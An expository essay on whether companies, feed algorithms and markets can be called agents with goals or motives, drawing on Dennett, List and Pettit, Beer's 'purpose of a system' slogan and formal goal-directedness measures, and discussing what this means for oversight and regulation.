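# Whether platforms, markets and other opaque large systems are agents with motives, and what follows for oversight

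## What it means to say that a platform or a market wants something

Companies, social media platforms and financial markets are large systems made of people, rules and, increasingly, software. They produce effects on a scale no individual could, and many of those effects match nobody's stated aim. People still talk about these systems as they talk about one another. An employee says "the company wants growth," a parent tells a teenager "the algorithm wants your attention," and a newsreader reports that "the market wants lower rates." Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether such sentences are ever literally true. The disagreement matters in practice because the ways of stopping a person from doing harm mostly do not work on a machine, and vice versa.

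The claim that a company wants something could be shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders want. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List rejects that reading of the claim that Microsoft intends to increase profits. Economists explain what firms do by modelling the firm itself as a rational actor. List argues that if we can't explain what something does without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. On his view, some companies are group agents, which are organised collectives with their own judgements and goals.

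The sentence about the algorithm is easier to put in literal terms. It means that engineers built software that ranks posts by how likely a user is to react to them, which the software can do without a concept of attention. By the sentence about the market, the newsreader probably means that traders have taken positions that would make prices rise if the central bank cut its rate and fall if it did not. Each trader wants to make money, and some would make it from higher rates. The market has no boardroom or ranking formula to which the wish for lower rates could belong.

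### One feed, four terms

A feed algorithm is the software that selects and orders what each user of a platform sees. According to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), the feed algorithm on most widely used platforms optimises some mix of likes, shares, comments, views and dwell time (how long a user lingers on a post). That mix is the feed's **objective**, the quantity that people build, train or reward a system to increase, whether or not the system represents it.

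An **effect** is whatever the system brings about, intended or not. A research review in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) links engagement-optimising feeds to anger and upset, and reports that users come to feel worse about the other political party when a feed amplifies hostile posts from that side. The evidence for other harms on its list is weaker; researchers have only speculated that high-stimulation feeds leave children less able to regulate their emotions. A feed can produce partisan hostility without anyone aiming for it. Young adults who took part in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suggested that people with strong opinions react more often and more intensely, so a ranking built on reactions promotes divisive posts even where most users would prefer something else.

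A **motive** is a goal that a system itself holds and that explains why it acted. One participant in the same study said of engagement-heavy feeds, "I wonder if there's money behind that." If there is, the motive belongs to the company or to people inside it, because the ranking software has no stake in revenue. The participant was also guessing from outside the company. A company could run the same ranking because its engineers believed that people click on what they like, so knowing the objective is not enough to identify the motive.

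The remaining term, **agent**, means a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as pursuing goals in light of information. The feed may be one, since a user who treats it as seeking reactions will correctly guess that an inflammatory post is going to climb. But an engineer who has read the ranking formula will make the same guess without referring to goals. Daniel Dennett's work on prediction addresses whether talk of goals adds anything.

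### The physical, design and intentional stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from what the thing is made of and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that each part will perform its function. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what information and goals it has, and predicts that it will do whatever is most reasonable given both.

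All three ways of predicting behavior give the same answer for a thermostat. A physicist can calculate when the temperature-sensitive part will move far enough to break a circuit. A householder who knows what thermostats are for expects the boiler to go off at the set temperature. One can also say that the thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is as warm as it wants. This last description is harmless, but it doesn't help anyone who already understands the device.

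Tracing the electricity through the machine would in principle predict a chess program's moves, but it would be hopeless in practice. Following the program's instructions step by step is a design-stance method, and by 1971, Dennett observed, the best programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict that way. An opponent could still work out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the position on the board, and expect the program to make it. Dennett (1981) estimated in *True Believers* that of the very many legal moves in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them, so the intentional stance rules out most moves even when it cannot pick out one.

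But the prediction rests on the assumptions that the machine is working as designed and that the design is a good one. The intentional stance doesn't reveal breakdowns or programming errors. Dennett pointed out that the same person can therefore sensibly use different stances for different jobs: the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

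Dennett himself raised the objection that this makes everything an agent, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. He answered that attributing the belief and desire adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit.

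Much market commentary fails in the same way. When share prices drop after a rate cut, a commentator may conclude that the market wanted a bigger one, but this infers the desire from the price movement it is meant to explain. The claim would have been a forecast that could turn out wrong if the commentator had said beforehand how large a cut the market wanted and what prices would do without it.

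Describing a thing as wanting something can be a little useful even when physics explains why the description works. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, and this advice was useful for protecting a water pump. "The market wants" may often be talk of this kind.

Dennett held that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street, and even the closing figure of the Dow Jones index. They would still miss something if they failed to see that indefinitely many different finger movements and vocal vibrations all count as ordering 500 shares of General Motors and have the same effect on the market. The pattern they miss depends on the beliefs and desires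 of the stockbroker who places the order, so the example does not show that the market is an intentional system too.

Agency in this sense also comes in degrees. The control unit of a simple thermostat could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if somebody wired it to different equipment. Dennett imagined adding a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the system could do fewer other jobs, and there are better grounds for saying that its internal states are about the warmth of the particular room it heats.

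*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contrasts animals with thermostats. An animal seeks food in many different ways, set off by different things it senses, and these behaviors share only a goal, with no single physiological mechanism behind them. In a thermostat, one mechanism accounts for everything it does. By that standard, a company that pursues growth by advertising, buying a rival and lobbying looks rather like the animal, while a feed that sorts posts by a score looks closer to the thermostat. Researchers have since tried to turn such comparisons into formal tests of agency.

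Many philosophers think prediction is the wrong criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that most defenders of the standard theory of action require an agent to have internal states with the right content, whether or not observers find it useful to treat it as an agent. List agrees. He thinks an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. Successful prediction is good evidence that a system has these features, but it isn't what makes the system an agent.

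The realists' one strong point is that people ascribe desires and intentions too readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel as evidence that people do this even when they watch animated objects interact. So the fact that "the algorithm wants your attention" sounds natural is no evidence that it is true. An outsider can at least measure whether ascribing motives to a system predicts its behaviour better than an observer could without them. That is the reason to define "agent" by predictive success here, and to name the stronger senses when they come up.

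### Acting on information and acting on one's own desires

In *Beyond Personhood*, the computer scientist Jessica Dai (2024) separates two views of agency that AI researchers tend to merge. On the mechanistic view, an agent is anything that can take in information and act on it. On the volitional view, which is the stronger sense and the one that matters for motives, an agent makes decisions in accordance with its own desires. Many AI systems are agents on the mechanistic view, and presumably a feed algorithm is too.

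Dai draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor for the volitional view, using his example of a computer that calculates a payroll. The machine is calculating a payroll only because people use it for that. If somebody ran the identical program to compute digits of pi, it would be computing pi. Taylor called this kind of purpose derivative, in contrast to the original purposes of animals and human beings, to whom things matter. The purpose of a more powerful computer would still be derivative, because a machine's capability doesn't determine whose purpose it serves.

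The feed resembles the payroll computer, but companies are harder to classify. After the recall of the Galaxy Note 7 phone, a Samsung executive, Gregory Lee, signed a letter in American newspapers that said "we are truly sorry" and promised to do better. *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility* (Altner, 2022) uses the letter to show how naturally people treat a corporation as something that plans, falls short and answers for it. The paper adds that corporations are also like tools, since people set them up for a purpose and redesign, split or close them when they stop serving it.

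According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez held that only individual persons have intrinsic intentions, which reside in a conscious mind. Groups have only "as if" intentions, attributed to them by analogy or by law. On this view, an organisation is more like a tool than an agent. Defenders of group agents reply that an organisation can hold a view most of its members reject, in which case it is hard to say which individuals' intention is being attributed to it.

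A motive, as defined above, needs at least part of what Taylor requires. The goal has to be the system's own, not just the use somebody else makes of the system. It is hard to say how much more a motive needs. The full volitional standard has a serious drawback for anyone who must work from evidence because, as Dai concedes, nobody can verify whether a system has original purpose.

### Prediction, responsibility and mind

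People arguing about whether a corporation or a platform is an agent often mix up three questions: whether calling it an agent helps predict what it does, whether anyone can properly hold it responsible, and whether it has conscious experiences. Dennett separated these questions from the beginning, writing that people treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of whether they think the machines are conscious or count as moral agents.

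Responsibility requires more than predictability. List gives three conditions: the capacity to judge choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, access to the information needed to make them, and control over what one does. An animal can be an agent without being capable of moral judgement. A hurricane is not blameworthy, even when it does enormous damage for which no human is much to blame. List thinks some corporations do meet the conditions because they have organisation-level procedures for weighing reasons, such as ethics committees and compliance departments.

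The law often treats an entity as an agent without requiring it to be a moral agent. Fourie distinguishes moral agency from legal agency, the ability to create, alter or end rights and duties by acting. A corporation can own property, make contracts and sue, whether or not philosophers agree that it has a conscience.

*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2016) argues tentatively that group agents lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one. List therefore holds that companies are real agents, that they can bear responsibility and that they probably feel nothing, and these three positions are consistent. A dog, by contrast, is an agent that has experiences but cannot sensibly be held responsible for what it does.

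The rest of this discussion covers prediction and responsibility. Whether a company has experiences would affect how people ought to treat it, but someone trying to stop it from poisoning a river doesn't need to settle that question.

### Why the answer matters for preventing harm

AI researchers use **alignment** to mean getting a system to act in accordance with the interests or values of specified people. Some writers extend the idea to companies, which List regards as a form of artificial intelligence running on social hardware. Whether a system counts as aligned depends on which people are specified. A feed may serve advertisers well but its users badly. *Bonsai* (2025) notes that maximising engagement often conflicts with users' explicit goals, and presents a system that builds feeds from users' ordinary-language descriptions of what they want to see. A feed that satisfied every user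 might still be bad for people who never open the app.

**Oversight** means watching a system from outside and being able to correct, restrict or halt it. People rely on it when they cannot be sure of alignment. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) say that how much oversight a system needs depends on how independently it acts. Software that follows a predefined workflow may need very little, while software that acts on its own may need much stricter testing and monitoring. Their account of AI agents does not require humanlike mental states, so an overseer can apply it without a theory of mind.

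Someone who has to prevent harm can try to persuade an agent, deter it or punish it. Persuasion works only on something that can respond to reasons. List notes that people can challenge a well-organised company in this way but can only manipulate a physical process. Deterrence requires only that the system register a threat and adjust to it, which a company with a legal department plainly does. Punishment is supposed to shape future conduct, and Dai doubts that any penalty could shape a language model's.

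Engineers have to change a mechanism such as a ranking formula, because it cannot be fined. *Bonsai* describes an experiment in which researchers moved antidemocratic posts further down a feed. Partisan animosity fell, and the users' experience did not suffer.

A regulator who mistakes a mechanism for an agent and appeals to its conscience will not change how it runs. A regulator who mistakes an agent for a mechanism may block one route to its goal, only for the agent to take another. For example, a company that makes its money from attention, if forced to change its ranking, still has every reason to win the attention back with notifications or autoplaying video. Most platforms present both problems, because a company that plausibly counts as an agent runs a feed that looks more like a mechanism, and sells the results in an advertising market where there is nobody to address. The regulator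 then has to work out which of these would respond to threats and which need to be rebuilt.

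## Inferring goals from behaviour alone

The British management consultant Stafford Beer coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does." Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. His clients kept telling him what their procedures were for, but the procedures often did something else, and managers could defend them indefinitely by restating the aim. In *What is cybernetics?*, an address at the University of Valladolid, Beer (2002) presented the slogan as "bald fact" and as a better starting point than anyone's good intentions. He saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose it constantly fails to achieve.

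In a line that Quality Digest quotes, Beer wrote that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions," and two observers may impute different purposes. When his car needed parts that the manufacturer was moving between repair shops, he guessed that the company saw a way to tie up less money in stock, but to him it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He also concluded from the poor rail connections to his home in west Wales that the network existed to discourage him from travelling by train. He acknowledged that such examples might be absurd.

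In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against the slogan with counterexamples. A cancer hospital may cure two-thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. New York's buses emit a great deal of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to move people around. These cases refute the slogan as a claim about motives, because what a system does includes its failures and side effects. They are weaker objections to Beer's advice about where an investigation should start.

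*Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* collects readers' objections and Alexander's answers to them (POSIWID is Beer's slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does"). The most common defence of the slogan was that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, an observer should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed, but objected that the slogan makes one possible explanation the only one, and that people mostly use it to pick out the effect they like least and declare it deliberate.

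One reply to the claim that constant failure rules out a purpose uses the example of Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israel out of the country's nuclear programme. Anyone who assumes the service is trying to keep Israel out will expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli messages, and will predict its behaviour far better than someone who is not allowed to assume this.

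Alexander applied the same reasoning to the hospital. If somebody offers it a cheap, easy policy that would raise its cure rate, it will eventually adopt it. If the rate is heading for 70% and somebody suggests getting it back to 66% by driving a doctor to alcoholism, the hospital will fire that person. "Cure as many as possible" and "cure 66%" both fit last year's figures, but only the first predicts what the hospital will do when its options change. So Alexander, like Beer, judges purposes by behaviour, but he includes behaviour that hasn't happened yet.

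One reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would drop its bad effects if it could keep the good ones. Alexander liked this test but thought it gave no clear answer for an organisation with factions. A charity's board, donors and junior staff might gladly help the same number of poor people without paying the chief executive, but the chief executive would not. The charity's actions are a compromise among them.

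Another reader defended treating a system as a black box because outsiders can't tell which of its effects anyone intended. Alexander pointed out that the same behaviour can fit many motives. President Biden's ban on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China would fit a wish to slow down Chinese AI, a grudge against Nvidia's chief executive, or a wish to keep Chinese people from playing video games. Most people dismiss the last of these because they know what policymakers say and who lobbies them. Someone who could observe only behaviour would have to run experiments or wait for the next ban. AI researchers have tried to work out how much such an observer could infer.

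### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's choice of stance into a calculation. They imagine an observer who watches a system receive an input and produce an output at each step. The observer can describe the system as a device, using a rule that maps the history so far directly to the probability of each output. Or the observer can describe it as an agent, by naming a goal and working out which outputs would best serve that goal in the system's environment.

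The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, and so averages over all the candidates. Each device rule gives some probability to the outputs that the system actually produced. The weighted average of those probabilities is $M_d$. In the most general version, rules with shorter descriptions get more weight. The observer then does the same for goals, allowing for an agent that takes a best action only some of the time, and calls the result $M_g$. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

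$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The probability that a system is an agent is high when goals predict its behaviour better than rules do. A falling stone is classed as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule and the goal are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves can play well without looking ahead, but describing it as trying to win at Go is much shorter than describing it mechanically, which would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

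Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals they allowed were reaching each of the balloons. Each device rule set the next move from the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead, which still permits hundreds of trillions of rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. It still favoured the agent description, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so the method does not require an agent to be very good at reaching its goal.

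Some results depended heavily on which descriptions the researchers had listed. In one run the triangle headed towards the magenta balloon, then turned towards the green one. An observer who assumed a single fixed goal would have called it a device. Once the researchers allowed for occasional changes of goal, the comparison overwhelmingly favoured the agent description. In another run the triangle followed the walls, and the comparison favoured the device description. But the four goals did not include "avoid walls", which an observer might have attributed to the triangle, so the run did not test that goal against the rule.

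The method only compares the two descriptions with each other. For 100 random moves, it gave "device" a probability of 0.92, although both descriptions predicted the moves badly.

### Ten disturbances

An invented example shows how much the conclusion depends on which rival hypotheses are compared. Suppose an experimenter disturbs a system ten times, and eight times it compensates by returning some quantity to its earlier level. The probability of compensation is 0.8 under the agent hypothesis and 0.3 under the device hypothesis. The experimenter initially gives the agent hypothesis a probability of only 0.1.

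Each compensation multiplies the odds in favour of the agent by 0.8/0.3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. Over the ten trials this comes to

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{8} \times \left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{2} \approx 209$$

The odds started at 1 to 9, so they end at about 23 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.96.

This is mostly evidence against a device that fits the results badly, although it looks like strong evidence of agency. Suppose another device has a fixed feedback rule ("when the quantity falls, push it back up") and also compensates with probability 0.8. It predicts all ten results exactly as well as the agent hypothesis does. If the experimenter splits the remaining 0.9 of prior probability equally between the two devices, the agent hypothesis ends up at about 0.18 and the feedback device at just over 0.8. The odds between those two are still 2 to 9, as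 they were before the trials, and another thousand trials of the same kind would not change them.

The experimenter needs a situation in which an agent and a feedback device would probably behave differently, because repeating a trial in which they would behave the same doesn't help to tell them apart, even after a thousand repetitions. Suppose the experimenter blocks the system's usual means of compensating but leaves a different route open. An agent might find the new route with probability 0.8, and a feedback device with probability 0.05. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by 16. If the odds started at 4.5 to 1 against an agent, two successes would bring them to about 57 to 1 in favour.

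A sceptic can answer by proposing a device with an extra rule for the blocked route, and another for the next block. Because the test favours short descriptions, each added rule counts against the device explanation. But Orseau and colleagues point out that this penalty is limited. With no restriction on computing power, one possible device is a program that itself works out how to pursue goals, so a description of an agent as a device never needs to be much longer than that program. They suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute, which reduces the problem. If the sceptic resorts to a goal-pursuing program, the dispute seems largely verbal, because a "device" that plans how to reach goals does everything this test means by an agent.

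### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a system's behaviour fits a goal, instead of sorting systems into agents and devices. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A researcher first chooses a goal and writes it as a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a score. For every average score that some behaviour could achieve, the researcher then constructs the most random behaviour that achieves it. Randomness here ("maximum entropy") is a way of assuming nothing about the system beyond its goal and how good it is at pursuing it. The researcher picks whichever of these model behaviours best predicts what the system really does, and compares it with blind guessing:

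$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*} \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $\Pi_U$ is the set of model behaviours, and $D$ runs over the system's decisions. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over what the system does. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues $U$ with some degree of competence than by treating every option as equally likely.

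The main illustration of maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The model that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move averages −0.50. For a model that chooses between left and right at random, the average is −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random gets zero.

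Unlike the agents-and-devices test, MEG doesn't compare the agent explanation with a mechanical one. In the invented example, the agent and the feedback device would both score 0.19 if there were just two options for each disturbance. MEG therefore can't distinguish a system that represents its goal from one that merely has a rule that serves it. A high score supports calling a system an agent in the predictive sense, but doesn't show whether it has a motive.

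The measure has some sensible features. Doubling every score in the utility function does not change the result, and a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. A system also scores lower for an easy goal than for a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target area, the agent's score for reaching it fell, even though the agent always behaved optimally, because more ways of behaving would have reached the target. For the same reason, a company that makes money in a boom when all its competitors do gives little evidence that it pursues profit.

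Other features of the measure make it hard to use as evidence against a platform. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, unless the researcher adds a minus sign for behaviour that does worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that when a system can affect a final result only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the final one. In such cases the measure cannot distinguish a means from an end. A feed that could affect revenue only through users' attention would score at least as high for attention as for revenue, even if its makers cared about attention only for the money.

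Researchers often don't know which goal to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of trying to influence users' preferences in an unknown direction. Researchers can then search over a whole class of utility functions and report the highest score, but searching that widely may turn up a goal in any system.

### Goals that fit anything

Some goal can be found to fit any behaviour. Dennett's lectern, for example, can be said to want to stay where it is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, whatever anyone asks for, and that could be said to have the goal of doing so. A single goal can even fit every possible system. If a utility function gives every outcome the same score, no choice can be a mistake, so any behaviour is consistent with it.

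The constant utility function is easy to deal with. It ranks all actions equally, so the best model of behaviour it allows is a random guess, and maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero. Tailor-made goals are harder to deal with because they predict behaviour perfectly. If a researcher allows goals about the system's own actions, and the class of utility functions is rich enough, every system whose choices are fully determined by its information gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

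One solution is to measure goal-directedness only towards things other than the actions themselves, such as where the mouse ends up. Another is to penalise complicated goals, as the most general version of the agents-and-devices test does. Beer's slogan, taken literally, has neither safeguard. It treats whatever a system has done as its purpose, which produces goals such as "cure 66%".

To test a platform for goals, someone has to decide which variables count as results. Time spent on an app seems a fair candidate because it depends partly on the users. "Showing posts with high predicted engagement" is a poor one because it nearly restates the ranking rule, so a feed would score well on it whatever else was true. The choice of variables can also hide a goal, because a system may steer strongly towards something nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score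 as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not as proof that the goal is absent.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues think such choices are unavoidable. They start from a standard definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these four conditions requires a prior commitment that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the set of commitments a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to one.

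Where an observer draws a system's boundary can affect the goal they infer. One of Alexander's readers suspected that San Francisco's homelessness organisations exist to keep homelessness going. Alexander replied that some of these groups build shelters while others stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does roughly what it says it does, and they look like a system that preserves homelessness only when an observer treats them all as one.

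The other conditions raise similar problems for a feed. The feed looks like the source of its own decisions if an observer's causal model leaves out the engineers who chose the ranking formula, but it may not if the model includes them. A formula that always gives the same ranking for the same data is fixed, but it is also adaptive in the sense that new data changes its output.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that treating agency as frame-dependent makes it a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. The paper proposes examining how a system's parts process information, and reserves agency for systems capable of the highest of three classes of processing. The objection identifies an unwelcome consequence of frame-dependence but doesn't show that frame-dependence is false. The proposed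 alternative also requires access to a system's internal workings, which an outsider usually lacks.

If agency depends on a reference frame, that may also be less of a problem than it sounds. Speed depends on one too, and a driver can still be wrong about how fast the car is going relative to the road. But physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, and agency has no such rules yet. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and the principles for choosing among them to later work. Until somebody supplies these, two observers who draw the boundary of a company differently may have no agreed way to compare their results.

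Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples about MEG, there is no cheese in the grid, so every path is equally good and a mouse searching for cheese looks just like a mouse wandering about. This is true, but an experiment can't provide evidence about a goal that makes no difference to the best action, which is a reason to test the mouse in a grid that has cheese.

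Behaviour alone doesn't settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, anything that relieves its hunger, or to stop another mouse from eating the cheese. Each description fits the same run. Similarly, a company that buys a competitor may want growth, higher prices, the competitor's engineers or safety from a takeover. More experiments can rule out some of these, but there is always a finer distinction that nobody has tested yet.

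Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognise it, though they acknowledge that the type of classifier they used may explain the result. The experiment was small and used artificial data, and it is weak evidence about what an investigator might find in a company's files, where people write their goals down.

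These arguments don't make all goal ascriptions equally good. Once an observer has fixed the boundary, the variables and the goal, the ascription predicts what will happen when somebody intervenes, and that prediction can fail. If a feed seeks reactions, it should change what it promotes when users start reacting to different things. If it keeps promoting the same posts, the ascription was wrong, whatever frame the observer prefers. Likewise, when the hospital fires the person with the plan for 66%, that refutes the claim that its goal is 66%. A causal test for collective agents also relies on interventions.

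The critics accept much of this. Abel and colleagues say that behaviour underdetermines goals "without intervention," and Rajcic and Søgaard want researchers to watch how systems behave in simulations as the constraints vary. They also say that they do not object to someone using the measures as rough tools and being open about the assumptions. At most, their arguments probably show that a claim about a system's goal is incomplete until it specifies the system, the alternatives and the change in circumstances that would show the claim to be false.

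### What a real test would require

MEG as it stands doesn't meet that standard. It scores how well a goal predicts behaviour under the conditions the researcher observed, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can change when conditions do. Two almost identical systems can even get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that happened to coincide with them, but leave this to future work.

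For a feed, either test would need a record of each ranking decision: what data the software had about the user, which posts were available, which ones it showed, and what the user did next. Outsiders can collect what appears on people's screens, but they generally can't see the posts that the feed didn't show, and without those they can't tell whether it chose the best one for any goal. MEG's inventors also say that nobody can compute it from observational data alone, because the researcher has to be able to try out other behaviours in the same environment. On a platform, this means giving comparable users different rankings and measuring reactions, time spent, revenue and how people feel afterwards.

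The most useful trials would be those in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. Some posts presumably attract many reactions but lose the company money, for example by driving away advertisers. A feed with a fixed formula for reactions will keep promoting them. If the company then rewrites the formula, that is evidence about the company's goal. An observer who had treated the feed and the company as a single system would have missed the difference between their goals.

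Observers get far fewer trials with a company as a whole. Regulators might close off an important source of its revenue only a few times in a decade, and other things change in the meantime. Records of options managers considered and rejected would help make up for this, because they show choices that never led to visible behaviour. As the invented example suggests, even two interventions can be informative if the hypotheses made sharply different predictions beforehand.

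Markets produce enormous amounts of data, but little of the kind needed to infer goals. Prices and volumes don't show who held which positions or what each trader would have done at a different price. Central banks and governments usually act in response to the market, so it is hard to tell what their actions caused. Even a clean intervention such as a price cap may not show whether the market pursued a goal or its members each adjusted separately. Rajcic and Søgaard show that adding a second mouse to the grid already causes problems for a measure built for one agent. Each mouse's best move can depend on what the other will do, and the computation needed to solve for both grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The problem is harder still for a stock exchange, where thousands of traders are all trying to guess what the others will do.

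## How an organisation can hold a view that most of its members reject

Companies are in one respect easier to study than stock exchanges, because they make many of their decisions in meetings, under written rules. Those rules can commit a company to a view that most people at the meeting reject, and philosophers who think companies are agents in their own right consider this important.

Suppose a manufacturer's board has three directors, A, B and C, who must decide whether to recall an electric heater. They agree that the company should recall it if, and only if, a fault makes the heater dangerous and customers would respond to a recall. A believes both things and favours the recall. B believes the fault is dangerous but expects customers to ignore a recall. C expects customers to respond but thinks the fault is harmless.

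| Director | Is the fault dangerous? | Would customers respond? | Should the company recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's reasoning is consistent. But if the board adopts the majority view on every question, it will hold that the fault is dangerous, that customers would respond, and that the company should not recall the heater. That contradicts the rule all three directors accept. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma, and it generalises a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

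The board can stay consistent by voting only on the two premises and letting the conclusion follow. It then recalls the heater, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Or it can vote only on the recall, and the heater stays on sale. This follows the majority on the recall itself, but if a safety inspector asks for the board's reasons, the board would have to deny either that the fault is dangerous or that customers would respond, and each of those claims is believed by two of the three directors. Any consistent set of answers to the three questions goes against a majority on at least one.

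An ordinary group of directors can face this dilemma. If each director is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of opinions about the premises, the dilemma arises in 6 of the 64 possible boards, or about 9%. The figure approaches 25% as the group gets very large. Real directors read the same reports and talk to each other, so the true rate could be quite different.

A board that votes on the premises can reach a decision that none of its directors supports. In this case the board has adopted A's opinion, but that won't always happen. Suppose the directors agree that a recall also requires the company to have enough spare parts, and each director now doubts just one of the three premises, a different one for each. All three oppose the recall, but each premise still passes by two votes to one, so the board orders it. Most boards would notice and think again, but the voting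 rule doesn't require them to.

Directors can also misstate their views to change the outcome. If B sees that the votes on the premises will lead to a recall, B can pretend to think the fault harmless. The premise that the fault is harmful then fails by two votes to one, so there is no recall. Anyone who later reads the minutes to find out what the board believed will find a majority for the view that the fault was harmless, which only one director held.

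### List and Pettit's conditions

Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that turn members' judgements into group judgements, and set three requirements that seem reasonable. The procedure should work for any consistent opinions that members might have, give every member the same weight, and treat all propositions alike, so that the group's view on each proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition. When a group has to judge two premises and whether both are true, no procedure that meets all three requirements can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers.

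A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. A company with a dominant founder gives up equal weight among its members. A board whose members all come from the same background may never produce the combinations of views that lead to inconsistency, so it can do without a procedure for handling them. Voting on the premises means giving up equal treatment of propositions, because the board's view on the recall no longer depends on what the directors think about the recall. List and Pettit also describe a less mechanical procedure, in which the group votes provisionally on each proposition and checks the result against what it has already accepted. If there is a conflict, the group discusses which of its judgements to change.

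Their book *Group Agency* (2011) gives the same three conditions for being an agent that List uses in his work on artificial intelligence, and the heater company can meet them. Its recorded position on the fault represents how things are, its safety policy sets out how it wants them to be, and its staff will write to customers and collect heaters when the board tells them to. If the staff ignored the board, the company would not meet the third condition, no matter how consistent the board's minutes were.

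The discursive dilemma shows that "the board favours a recall" doesn't just mean that most directors do. A second board might have one director who favours the recall and two who reject both premises. On either board, a direct vote on the recall would be two to one against. Yet the first board recalls the heater, while the second rejects both premises and leaves it on sale. An observer who knows only what the directors think about the recall can't tell which will happen.

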